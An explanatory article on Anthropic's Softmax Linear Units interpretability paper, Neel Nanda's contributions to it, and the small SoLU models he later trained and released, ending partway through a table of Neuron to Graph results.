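# Neel Nanda and Anthropic's Softmax Linear Units (SoLU) paper

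## Neurons with several meanings, and Nanda's part in the paper

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is an activation function, one of the simple non-linear steps a neural network applies to its internal numbers as it turns an input into an output. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in June 2022 in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to make a language model's individual neurons easier for a person to understand while keeping its performance the same, whereas most new activation functions are meant to make networks train or perform better. It worked fairly well. In blinded checks on models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find an explanation rose from roughly 35% to roughly 60%. But the team also found signs that the new models held other information in small activations, where it was harder to see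 than before.

Neel Nanda is the fourth of the paper's 33 authors and worked on it before leaving Anthropic. He took part in the conversations that produced the ideas, looked through neurons by hand and helped with the writing. Colleagues trained the models and ran the blinded checks.

### What a neuron is, and why it might stand for one thing

Modern language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at each position. For every position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. Attention layers, which move information from one position to another, alternate with MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron, the classic form of neural network), which process each position separately.

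Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the three steps inside an MLP layer, using the sizes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. First, a linear map turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into a hidden state of 3,072 numbers. An activation function, normally GELU, then acts on each of the 3,072, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing negative ones to nearly zero. Finally, a second linear map turns the result back into 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

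A neuron is one element of that hidden state, after the activation function. Each neuron has a set of input weights, which determine what makes it fire, and a set of output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream when it does. The layer's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its output weights, plus a constant.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow, want to know what each of these activations means. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for. Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as that the text is Python code or that a token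 ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Nanda admits that the term is fuzzy and prefers to explain it by examples. A space with thousands of dimensions is far too large to explore point by point, but if it breaks down into separate features, a researcher can study them one at a time.

There is some reason to expect a feature to sit on a single neuron in the hidden state of an MLP layer. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden state would change what the function does. Researchers say the hidden state has a "privileged basis". In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a single entry to represent a feature. One could rotate the whole space, changing every number in it, and undo the rotation in the weights of the layers that read from it, and the model's predictions would stay the same.

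An example with two neurons shows why it helps a model to give each feature its own neuron. For simplicity, suppose the neurons use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Feature A adds 1 to both neurons, while feature B adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. A alone produces (1, 1), and B alone produces (1, 0) because ReLU changes the −1 to 0. Together they produce (2, 0), not the (2, 1) you would get by adding the separate results, because B has cancelled A's effect on the second neuron. If each feature had its own neuron, neither would interfere with the other. Nanda made the same general point in February 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk. He said that a model with one feature per neuron can handle its features independently because GELU acts on each neuron separately.

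This argument is about incentives and guarantees nothing. In image models, though, the hope had often proved right. Researchers had found neurons for curves, cars and particular famous people. Some of this evidence is very good. Cammarata and colleagues wrote two papers and gave seven lines of evidence to establish that a handful of neurons in a vision model detect curves.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

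Many neurons respond to more than one feature. The SoLU paper gives one example, a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to only one feature monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons were an especially severe problem in transformer language models.

*Softmax Linear Units* concedes that a polysemantic neuron might be tracking a single property that humans fail to recognise, such as a deep similarity between a cat's paw and the front of a car. Neurons that looked senseless have occasionally become obvious once somebody found the right hypothesis. Still, the paper considers it simpler to suppose that the network has put several unrelated features on one neuron.

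The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but when *n* is large it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature is a direction, a layer of 3,072 neurons can represent many more than 3,072 features, provided the model can still work despite some interference, where the presence of one feature makes others look faintly present too.

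Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. Nanda works through the simplest case, in which two features share one direction, pointing opposite ways along it. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, the direction is useful about 2% of the time, and the two features collide in about 0.01% of inputs. Most features a language model could usefully detect are at least that rare, since very little text is Harry Potter, base64 or a table drawn in plain characters. During training, the activation function pushes the network towards one feature per neuron, while the number of rare features pushes it towards sharing. Elhage and colleagues expected most features to share neurons, with perhaps a few very important ones getting their own.

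Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Nanda points out that superposition implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer could also hold exactly as many features as neurons, in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Every neuron would then look polysemantic, and a researcher could fix the problem by finding the right rotation. Under superposition no rotation helps, because 3,072 axes can't match more than 3,072 features one to one.

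In mid-2022 the hypothesis had little evidence behind it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that people in the field treated it as the default because it seemed intuitively more compelling than its rivals. If it was true, getting rid of polysemantic neurons would make a model perform worse, because models benefit from having features share neurons. The team considered training models to have less superposition, or training them as usual and untangling the features afterwards. They chose to try the first approach because they guessed it would be easier.

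### Why the team needed to get past this

Six months before the SoLU paper, the same group had reverse-engineered some small transformers without needing to understand neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with one or two layers and no MLP layers. In a one-layer model of this kind, once one knows which positions the attention layer attends to, everything else is matrix multiplication. The team could therefore expand the model into a sum of paths from input tokens to output tokens. One path holds statistics on which token tends to follow which. The others hold patterns with a gap in them, such as "keep … in" making "mind" more likely. The team didn't have to interpret the model's intermediate values, because the expanded form doesn't refer to them.

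This trick doesn't work across an activation function, because one cannot multiply matrices through a non-linear step. Understanding a transformer with MLP layers seemed to require finding out what the hidden state encodes, and polysemantic neurons made that difficult. In the 2021 paper the team reported "much less success" with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, has 96 layers in which attention and MLP blocks alternate, so a theory of attention alone leaves out half the blocks. A follow-up paper in early 2022 extended the attention results to models with up to 13 billion parameters, leaving the work on MLP layers further behind. The team had made very little progress in any model on the first MLP layer, the one nearest the input, "despite significant effort".

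### What Nanda did

Nanda writes in *About Me* that he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, and then joined Anthropic as a language model interpretability researcher under Chris Olah, who had led the earlier research on neurons in image models. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said the field attracted him because it was tiny, was led by Olah, and seemed to be getting real insight into systems nobody understood. He also thought a newcomer might reach its forefront within a year. He is listed second on the 2021 paper, after Nelson Elhage.

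The SoLU paper marks Nanda as a core research contributor. Another mark by his name reads "Work done while at Anthropic", so he had left by the time the paper came out on 27 June 2022. He appears in three places in the statement of contributions at the end of the paper.

The ideas came from conversations among Nanda, Olah, Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Tristan Hume, and the statement names no single inventor of the function. Nanda, Elhage, Olsson and Hume also did "qualitative explorations of neurons", which means reading the texts on which a neuron fires and trying to work out what it responds to. Olah did the most of this, across models of different sizes. Nanda and the same three colleagues also made significant contributions to the writing, working from a draft by Olah and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

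Nanda was one of the handful of people who worked on the research itself, while most of the paper's 33 authors contributed infrastructure, advice or comments. He did not invent SoLU or make the measurement behind the 60% figure. Elhage implemented and trained the SoLU models, on infrastructure that much of Anthropic's technical staff had built. Elhage, Hume and Amodei systematically measured how many neurons people could interpret, which produced the paper's headline figures. Elhage built the tools for browsing neurons, with help from Hume, Olsson and Olah. Olah and Amodei managed the project.

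In the Inside View interview, Nanda called the 2021 paper the best he had been part of. His *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* puts that paper in the first of four priority groups and the SoLU paper in the third. He tells newcomers to skip the SoLU paper's section on performance, skim the one on the function itself, and closely read the background on superposition and the description of the neurons the team found. He calls the description of the neurons the best resource he knows on what MLP layers do at different depths of a transformer. It is also the part of the research he contributed to, though the paper does not attribute any particular neuron to him, and attributes most of them to no one.

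### The neurons the team found

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration was informal. They did not compare SoLU models with ordinary ones at this stage, and they are not highly confident in their account of most individual neurons. However, they report that they had been unable to find most of these things before they had SoLU models.

The clearest case comes from a model with a single layer. One of its neurons appears to fire precisely on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits that turns up in web addresses. For most neurons in most models, the only evidence for such a label is the text on which the neuron fires. A one-layer model provides a second source of evidence, because the only step after the MLP layer is a linear map from the residual stream to a score for each possible next token. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by that map shows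 how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary when it fires. Apart from a complication over normalisation, this is the neuron's whole effect on the model's behaviour. The base64 neuron's effect matches its label, since it raises the scores of fragments of random-looking mixed-case text and lowers those of common English words. The neuron can be described by the rule that in base64 text, the next token is probably base64 too. Other neurons in the same model respond to text in capitals, or to a number followed by a comma, such as the "4," in "4,096".

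That cross-check is very useful because it comes from the weights and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at spotting patterns in text. But it is evidence about what the neuron does when it fires, and it doesn't rule out that the neuron also fires, more weakly, on something unrelated.

In larger models, with 16 to 64 layers, the kinds of neurons varied with depth. Near the input, many neurons seem to correct for problems caused by splitting text into tokens. One recognizes the word "Trending" by firing on "ing" when the previous token was "Trend". Others distinguish between uses of the same token. The team found three neurons for the token "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English verb. Different neurons also respond to the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and HTML. The team calls this de-tokenization. SoLU made the biggest difference in these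 early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress.

Neurons near the output often do the reverse. To produce the word "nappies", a model has to emit three pieces, n|app|ies, and one late neuron fires on "n" and raises the probability of "app". Another fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", as part of "stragglers". "Softmax Linear Units" compares this to having extra items in the output vocabulary that are available only in the right context.

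The middle layers held more abstract neurons. One fires on numbers, written as digits or words, when and only when they count people. Another seems to help the model read columns in plain-text tables. Some resembled neurons that other researchers had found in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, such as neurons for famous people and for regions of the world. That overlap is suggestive, given how differently the two kinds of model learn, but "Softmax Linear Units" mentions it only in passing.

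They also noticed what they call neuron splitting. Where a small model has one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers in base 16, common in computing), a larger model may have separate neurons for individual characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. A neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context can also split, with the German "die" getting its own neuron. This would make sense if features compete for a limited number of neurons and a larger model has enough neurons for finer distinctions, though the team did not investigate it in detail. A catalogue of one model's neurons may therefore not carry over to a model of another size.

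### Sensory neurons, motor neurons and Nanda's caution

Nanda later gave this picture a biological gloss. In his glossary he compares the early neurons to sensory neurons, which turn raw input into a form the rest of the system can use, and the late ones to motor neurons, which turn a finished decision into the exact output that the task demands. On AXRP he put a third kind, reasoning neurons, between them, and used the "nappies" neuron to illustrate the motor end. (He remembered the word as two tokens; in the paper it is three.)

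When asked which of these the field understood well, he said the simplistic answer was the two ends, but he doubted even that, partly because "we're currently just kind of bad at everything". He saw two limits to the comparison. First, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so information can pass directly from an early layer to a late one, which blurs the boundaries between early, middle and late. Second, the comparison covers only neurons, but much of a transformer's computation is attention, which identifies the earlier positions that matter and fetches information from them. That work is hard to class as sensing, reasoning or acting.

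He is even more cautious about individual examples. In the glossary, he takes them as evidence that a feature is important enough for the model to devote some of its parameters to it, perhaps less than a whole neuron's worth. He does not consider them good evidence that a neuron represents only that feature. By that standard, the "nappies" neuron is good evidence that the model tracks being partway through the word. A list of the neuron's strongest examples cannot show whether it also represents other things when it fires less strongly.

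## How SoLU works and what Anthropic's tests found

### From GELU to SoLU

GELU, the activation function that SoLU replaces, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as x * Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. About 98% of draws fall below 2, so an input of 2 becomes about 1.95. Only about 2% fall below −2, so an input of −2 becomes about −0.05. They also give a fast approximation, x * sigmoid(1.702x), where the sigmoid function, exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1), rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

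Elhage and colleagues started from this approximation and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax. The two functions are close relatives. Since 1 is exp(0), a sigmoid splits a total of 1 between two options, one with a score of x and one with a score of zero. A softmax splits the total among any number of options, by taking exp of every score and dividing each result by their sum. In SoLU the options are the neurons of an MLP layer, and the scores are their inputs:

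SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the neurons' inputs at one token, and the multiplication goes neuron by neuron. The factor of 1.7 drops out. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU loosely as scaling an input by how much greater it is than other inputs, but in GELU those other inputs are imaginary draws from the bell curve. In SoLU they are the other neurons in the layer. (The team split its larger models across several processors, and there each neuron competes only with the neurons on its own processor. In informal experiments this made little difference.)

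### Why SoLU favours features on single neurons

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the function with a layer of four neurons. Their first example mixes large and small inputs:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

Since exp(4) is about 55 and exp(1) is about 2.7, each large input gets a share of about 48% and each small one about 2%. The large inputs lose half their size, but the small ones almost vanish. The team calls this lateral inhibition. Two more examples compare an activation on one neuron with an activation spread over all four:

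SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

The first result is actually about 3.8, not 4, but the activation still keeps nearly all of its size, while the spread-out one shrinks to a quarter. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2), which is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), also shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the difference isn't explained by (1, 1, 1, 1) being a shorter vector.

SoLU is also superlinear, meaning that a neuron's output grows faster than its input. If three neurons stay at zero and the fourth goes from 1 to 2, the fourth neuron's output roughly triples, from about 0.48 to 1.42. A feature concentrated on one neuron therefore reaches the later layers at nearly full strength, while the same feature spread over hundreds of neurons arrives very faint. If the model needs the feature to make good predictions, there is pressure during training to move it onto a neuron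 of its own.

However, the formula only penalises spreading one feature over many neurons. It does not stop two features from using the same neuron at different times. If a neuron's input is 4 on both base64 text and Korean text, and the other neurons stay near zero, SoLU passes the input through in both cases. The team hoped that penalising spreading would reduce this sharing too.

### The cost in performance, and the LayerNorm that removed it

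In early experiments, SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but it made the models worse at predicting text. They performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was larger for bigger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop. The drop also made SoLU impractical. Elhage and colleagues point out that the largest models cost millions of dollars to train, and that few companies would spend millions more for the same performance.

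They fixed this by adding a LayerNorm right after SoLU, expecting it to help with the scale of the activations and make training easier. To measure the result, they trained pairs of models, one with GELU and one with SoLU plus the extra LayerNorm, at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. They expressed any difference in loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, as a difference in model size. For example, if ordinary models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters reach losses of 2.3 and 2.1, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 would score 2, because it performs like a model twice its size.

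Every SoLU model scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. The team thinks the differences are probably noise. Results on seven sets of test questions were similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. If anything, the comparison favours the ordinary models, because the team reused training settings chosen for those models without tuning them for SoLU.

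### How LayerNorm lets spread-out features back in

The extra LayerNorm fixed the performance but partly undid the purpose of SoLU. A LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and bias to each neuron. If every number in the list shrinks tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. So when SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its activation is spread over many neurons, the LayerNorm makes it large again.

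Elhage and colleagues make this point in general terms, without numbers. The following example is of the same kind as theirs but does not come from their paper. If the model represents a feature with the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), SoLU turns it into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), in which no neuron fires strongly. These four numbers have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the LayerNorm restores the original spread-out pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1). The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0) after SoLU and about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) after the LayerNorm. After SoLU it is six times as long as the spread-out vector, but the LayerNorm makes their lengths equal.

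A LayerNorm can amplify faint patterns without making strong ones enormous, because it computes a new scale for each token. Larger output weights could not have done this, because a weight multiplies a neuron's activation by the same amount on every token.

There is a neat algebraic way to see how much the LayerNorm undoes. The softmax divides every neuron's exp(x) by the same sum, and a LayerNorm ignores any factor that all the neurons share. The sum therefore cancels:

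LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

A model trained with x * exp(x), which has no softmax, would behave identically. That function is still superlinear, so it still amplifies large inputs relative to small ones. But the softmax's denominator, which made the neurons compete, no longer affects the model's behavior. It only affects the activations researchers see, because the team measures them after SoLU and before the LayerNorm. The denominator varies from token to token, so it can change which texts rank as a neuron's strongest examples.

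### The blinded test

The team then tested whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret. Establishing what one neuron does can take weeks, so they checked only whether a plausible explanation was apparent at first glance. Three authors acted as judges, spending one to two minutes on each neuron. They saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens that made the neuron fire highlighted in darker or lighter red. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

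At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from the matching ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, bringing the total to 660.

| Model | Neurons marked interpretable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
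| Ordinary, 64 layers | 33% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 64 layers | 42% |
| LayerNorm without SoLU, 16 layers | about halfway between ordinary and SoLU |

For models of up to 40 layers, the 25-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, because the four model sizes together give 240 SoLU neurons and 240 baseline neurons. The 64-layer result is much weaker. With 60 neurons per model, 42% against 33% is a difference of about five neurons. If the two models had equal shares of interpretable neurons, samples of this size would still show a gap at least that wide about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 25. The test therefore does not establish that SoLU helps at 64 layers, and how much its benefit shrinks at that size, if at all, remains very uncertain.

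Elhage and colleagues treat the smaller gain as real and offer two possible reasons. Neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts that a judge is less likely to recognise in two minutes, or something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. They had the impression that the 64-layer model's concepts were more sophisticated, but they tested neither explanation.

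The model with only a LayerNorm fell about halfway, which suggests that the LayerNorm produced some of the improvement by itself, though 60 neurons are again too few to place it precisely. The team did not include SoLU without LayerNorm in the blinded test, so no figures support its early impression that SoLU alone made neurons much clearer.

The judges also disagreed about ordinary neurons. One marked about 20% as interpretable and the other two about 40%, though all three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons. When they discussed this after the test, they found that the stricter judge was less willing to ignore weak firings. The team says the true effect might be larger under a strict definition of interpretability but does not rely on this. That caution is reasonable because SoLU shrinks weak activations before the judges see them, so a judge who dislikes weak, unrelated firings would prefer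 SoLU neurons even if the information had only been hidden.

### What a neuron's strongest examples leave out

Nanda's caution about individual neurons also applies to the test as a whole, which is much better evidence that neurons react strongly to a feature than that they react only to it. A neuron could get a perfect score because its top 20 snippets are all about music, yet fire half as strongly on ten other things. The snippets also rarely showed where a neuron should have fired but didn't, so a neuron that responds only to songs by one band could look like a neuron for music in general.

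Nanda called the paper's metrics "somewhat limited" in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, part of his January 2023 series on open problems, and asked readers to find more reliable or more scalable ones. How much this limitation matters depends partly on the definition of "monosemantic". Nanda writes in his glossary that he would probably still use the word for a neuron that fires very strongly on one feature and a little on many others. That usage is reasonable, but the small activations still matter if a LayerNorm later enlarges them.

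Elhage and colleagues later came to a similar view, writing in a caveat added after publication that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean large activations. This concern applies to SoLU, which pushes features onto large activations, the only ones the test examines. A high score could therefore mean that a model has fewer polysemantic neurons, or that the extra meanings have moved to smaller activations. They conclude that the metric is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models, though strong activations can still point to a feature worth studying.

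### The "left/right" neuron

Before publication, the team looked for signs that SoLU had only moved the hard-to-interpret features elsewhere in the model. They suspected that SoLU models have two tiers of features. The first would be features on single neurons, which dominate whenever they are present. The second would be features spread across many neurons with small activations. When no single-neuron feature is present, the LayerNorm would enlarge these activations enough to affect the model's predictions.

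They collected texts on which a neuron fired at many different strengths, and compared its activations before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had the strong impression that many more of the examples after the LayerNorm were unrelated to the neuron's apparent feature, especially among the weaker activations.

One author then checked this more carefully on a single neuron, which seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. The team says the result might be biased, but they believe it because the effect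 was so striking.

For this reason, Elhage and colleagues call SoLU a "double-edged sword". It makes some features much easier to study, but they suspect it makes many others, which the model needs for its performance, harder to study than in an ordinary model. A researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations might think she had found every feature. SoLU also makes it harder to trace how a model computes something, because each neuron's activation depends on all the others, whereas a GELU neuron's activation depends only on its own input. The team still considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand many more features than before.

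### Whether superposition moved into the small activations

The best evidence of superposition in these models is that they performed worse when SoLU made it harder to represent features spread across neurons, and recovered when an added LayerNorm made it easier again. Elhage and colleagues call this the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis over its rivals, "albeit circumstantial". That seems right. The LayerNorm could also have helped by making training easier, which is why they added it. They attribute at least part of the recovery to superposition, but they did not separate the two effects.

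The "left/right" check supports the same explanation, but it directly shows only polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron takes part in things unrelated to its main feature. It does not show superposition, where the layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic paper, reports training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

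Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is always right about A and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. They concluded that changes to a language model's architecture could not make it fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model after training.

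Nanda treated the LayerNorm explanation as speculation and proposed testing it on a one-layer SoLU model he had trained, by checking how much the LayerNorm's scaling varies between tokens, looking for neurons with low activations but large effects on the output, and looking for tokens where the whole layer has a large effect but no single neuron does. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried all three at a hackathon, in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. The scaling varied with the length and type of text, but in ways they couldn't explain. When they removed the smallest 10% of activations one by one, no group stood out as unusually important. They found no compelling evidence for the hypothesis and left the question open. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because they worked quickly, used few prompts and warned that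 their results might contain errors. Removing one neuron at a time is also a poor way to find a feature spread thinly over many.

More recent descriptions of SoLU tend to leave out the uncertainty. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that the suppressed neurons remain polysemantic, with many features compressed into them, and lists displaced superposition as the method's main limitation. The algebra shows that a LayerNorm can bring spread-out features back, and the 2022 experiments suggest that it does. Nobody on the original team measured how many features a SoLU model hides this way or how much of its performance depends on them.

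## The SoLU models that Nanda trained and released

After leaving Anthropic, Nanda trained his own SoLU models and released them publicly. These are separate from the models in the Anthropic paper, so its figure of roughly 60% interpretable neurons may not apply to them. Nanda's largest model has 12 layers and 340 million parameters, while Anthropic trained SoLU models with up to 50 billion parameters.

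Nanda distributes the SoLU models through TransformerLens, an open-source library for loading language models and inspecting or editing their activations. In the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he says he wrote TransformerLens because the open-source tools he found as an independent researcher left him "extremely frustrated". Plenty of software existed for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. He modelled the library's core features on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic.

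### The toy models and the larger ones

The notebook lists 12 toy language models with one to four layers. Each depth comes in three versions: one with only attention layers, one that adds MLP layers with GELU, and one that adds them with SoLU. All have a residual stream of 512 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. Nanda trained them on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text from C4 and 20% Python code.

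Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and saw the same text in the same order, so a pair such as gelu-1l and solu-1l gives a fairly clean comparison. But the SoLU versions include the extra LayerNorm, and the collection has no GELU model with that LayerNorm, so comparing the pairs cannot separate its effect from SoLU's. In Anthropic's test, the LayerNorm alone seemed to produce about half of the improvement.

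He also trained two series of larger SoLU models. He trained the newer series on the same mix of text as the toy models, and the older one on the Pile, a large and varied public dataset that includes a lot of code.

| Models | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| gelu-1l to gelu-4l, solu-1l to solu-4l | about 3 million per layer | 22 billion tokens of C4 and Python |
| solu-6l, solu-8l, solu-10l, solu-12l | 40, 100, 200 and 340 million | 30 billion tokens of C4 and Python |
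| solu-1l-pile, solu-2l-pile, solu-4l-pile | 13 million each | 15 billion tokens of the Pile |
| solu-6l-pile, solu-8l-pile, solu-10l-pile, solu-12l-pile | 40, 100, 200 and 340 million | 15 billion tokens of the Pile |

The three smallest Pile models have the same number of parameters despite their different depths, so the shallower ones must have wider layers. As a result, solu-1l and solu-1l-pile differ in size as well as training text, and a researcher can't attribute other differences between them to the text alone.

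The files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fit these descriptions, except that the parameter counts leave out the maps between tokens and the residual stream. The final weights of Nanda's four-layer toy model, *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code*, are in a 255-megabyte file. At four bytes per number, that is about 64 million numbers, of which 13 million belong to the attention and MLP layers. Hugging Face also has at least one model that the notebook doesn't list, the one-layer, 128-wide *SoLU_1L128W_C4_Width_Scan*.

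Nanda saved about 200 checkpoints of each listed model during training, so a researcher can follow how a neuron develops. The models will probably give bad results on any text that doesn't begin with a special token.

### Looking at a neuron

A researcher can load the one-layer model with one line of Python, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("solu-1l")`, then run text through it and save every activation. She can also change an activation partway through and see how the prediction changes. She can repeat the analysis on the matching GELU model by replacing "solu-1l" with "gelu-1l".

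Researchers can look for neurons to study on Neuroscope, a website Nanda built with a page for each neuron in several models. Each page shows the 20 texts on which the neuron fires most strongly. Neuron 456 in the one-layer SoLU model, for example, fires on "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on arts and crafts blogs.

In a SoLU model, a neuron's "activation" could mean SoLU's input, its output, or the value after the LayerNorm that follows. Nanda uses SoLU's output, which TransformerLens labels "hook_mid". He is unsure about this choice and thinks the other two are also worth exploring. If the LayerNorm enlarges small activations, a neuron can affect the model's predictions on texts that rank far below the top 20 by hook_mid.

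The top 20 also depend on which texts the researcher searches. Nanda pointed to earlier work on BERT, a Google language model, that found a neuron whose meaning seemed to change with the dataset: song lyrics for trivia questions, historical events for Wikipedia, and taking objects out of containers for books. He suggested looking for the same effect in his SoLU models, where a neuron could appear to mean one thing in web text and another in Python.

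### Why Nanda chose small models

Nanda studies toy models mainly because they are much easier to make progress on. People already understand a model's input and output, and a toy model has little room for complexity between them. In December 2022 he wrote that nobody had yet published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron, and he recommended starting with one-layer models, where a neuron's output goes straight into the prediction of the next token.

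Nanda calls it a "pretty valid" objection to studying small models that researchers ultimately want to understand large ones. He replies that small models can contain mechanisms that recur in large ones. His best example is induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. He and his colleagues found them in a two-layer model and then in every larger model they examined. Researchers might also learn from small models which methods work, though he is less sure of this because some methods that work well on toy models seem to generalise poorly. He guesses that enough carries over to justify a significant amount of work. Induction heads are good evidence that this is true of attention layers, but they are little evidence about neurons.

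He also warns that SoLU neurons are easier to read but "more of a headache" to reverse-engineer. To work out when one neuron fires, a researcher needs the input weights of every neuron in the layer, because the softmax and then the LayerNorm mix the neurons together.

In a layer of four neurons, if the first has an input of 4 and the others have inputs of 0, the first neuron's activation is about 3.8 after SoLU and 1.7 after the LayerNorm. If the second neuron's input also rises to 4, the first neuron's activation falls to about 2.0 after SoLU and 1.0 after the LayerNorm, although its own input hasn't changed. In a GELU model, the first neuron's activation would be about 4 in both cases.

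### The questions he asked, and the answers so far

In his series of open problems, Nanda asked other researchers to use these models to check whether SoLU neurons would still look more interpretable than GELU neurons in his matched pairs, as the SoLU paper had found. He suggested spending a minute on each neuron's top 10 texts. This test would take little effort, but no one seems to have published results from it on his models. The evidence that SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret still comes almost entirely from Anthropic's own judges.

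He also asked for a more reliable or scalable measure than human judgement. The most substantial attempt on his models is *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). They wrote a program that builds a description of each neuron and tests how well it predicts when the neuron fires. They ran it on a six-layer SoLU model, with 3,072 neurons per layer, that Nanda had trained on the Pile.

For each neuron, the program takes 10 of the 20 texts on Neuroscope and finds the token in each where the neuron fires most strongly. It cuts the preceding text down to the shortest piece that keeps at least half of the activation. It then blanks out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones matter, uses a second language model to suggest replacements for those, and keeps the replacements that still produce more than half of the activation. Finally, it merges the results into a graph showing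 which tokens make the neuron fire and in what context.

Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on the other 10 texts, counting a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. The table gives precision, the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall, the share of real firings that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two into one score. The last column gives the F1 score for predicting firings from a list of the tokens on which the neuron had fired, ignoring context.

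| Layer (0 is nearest the input) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of token list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
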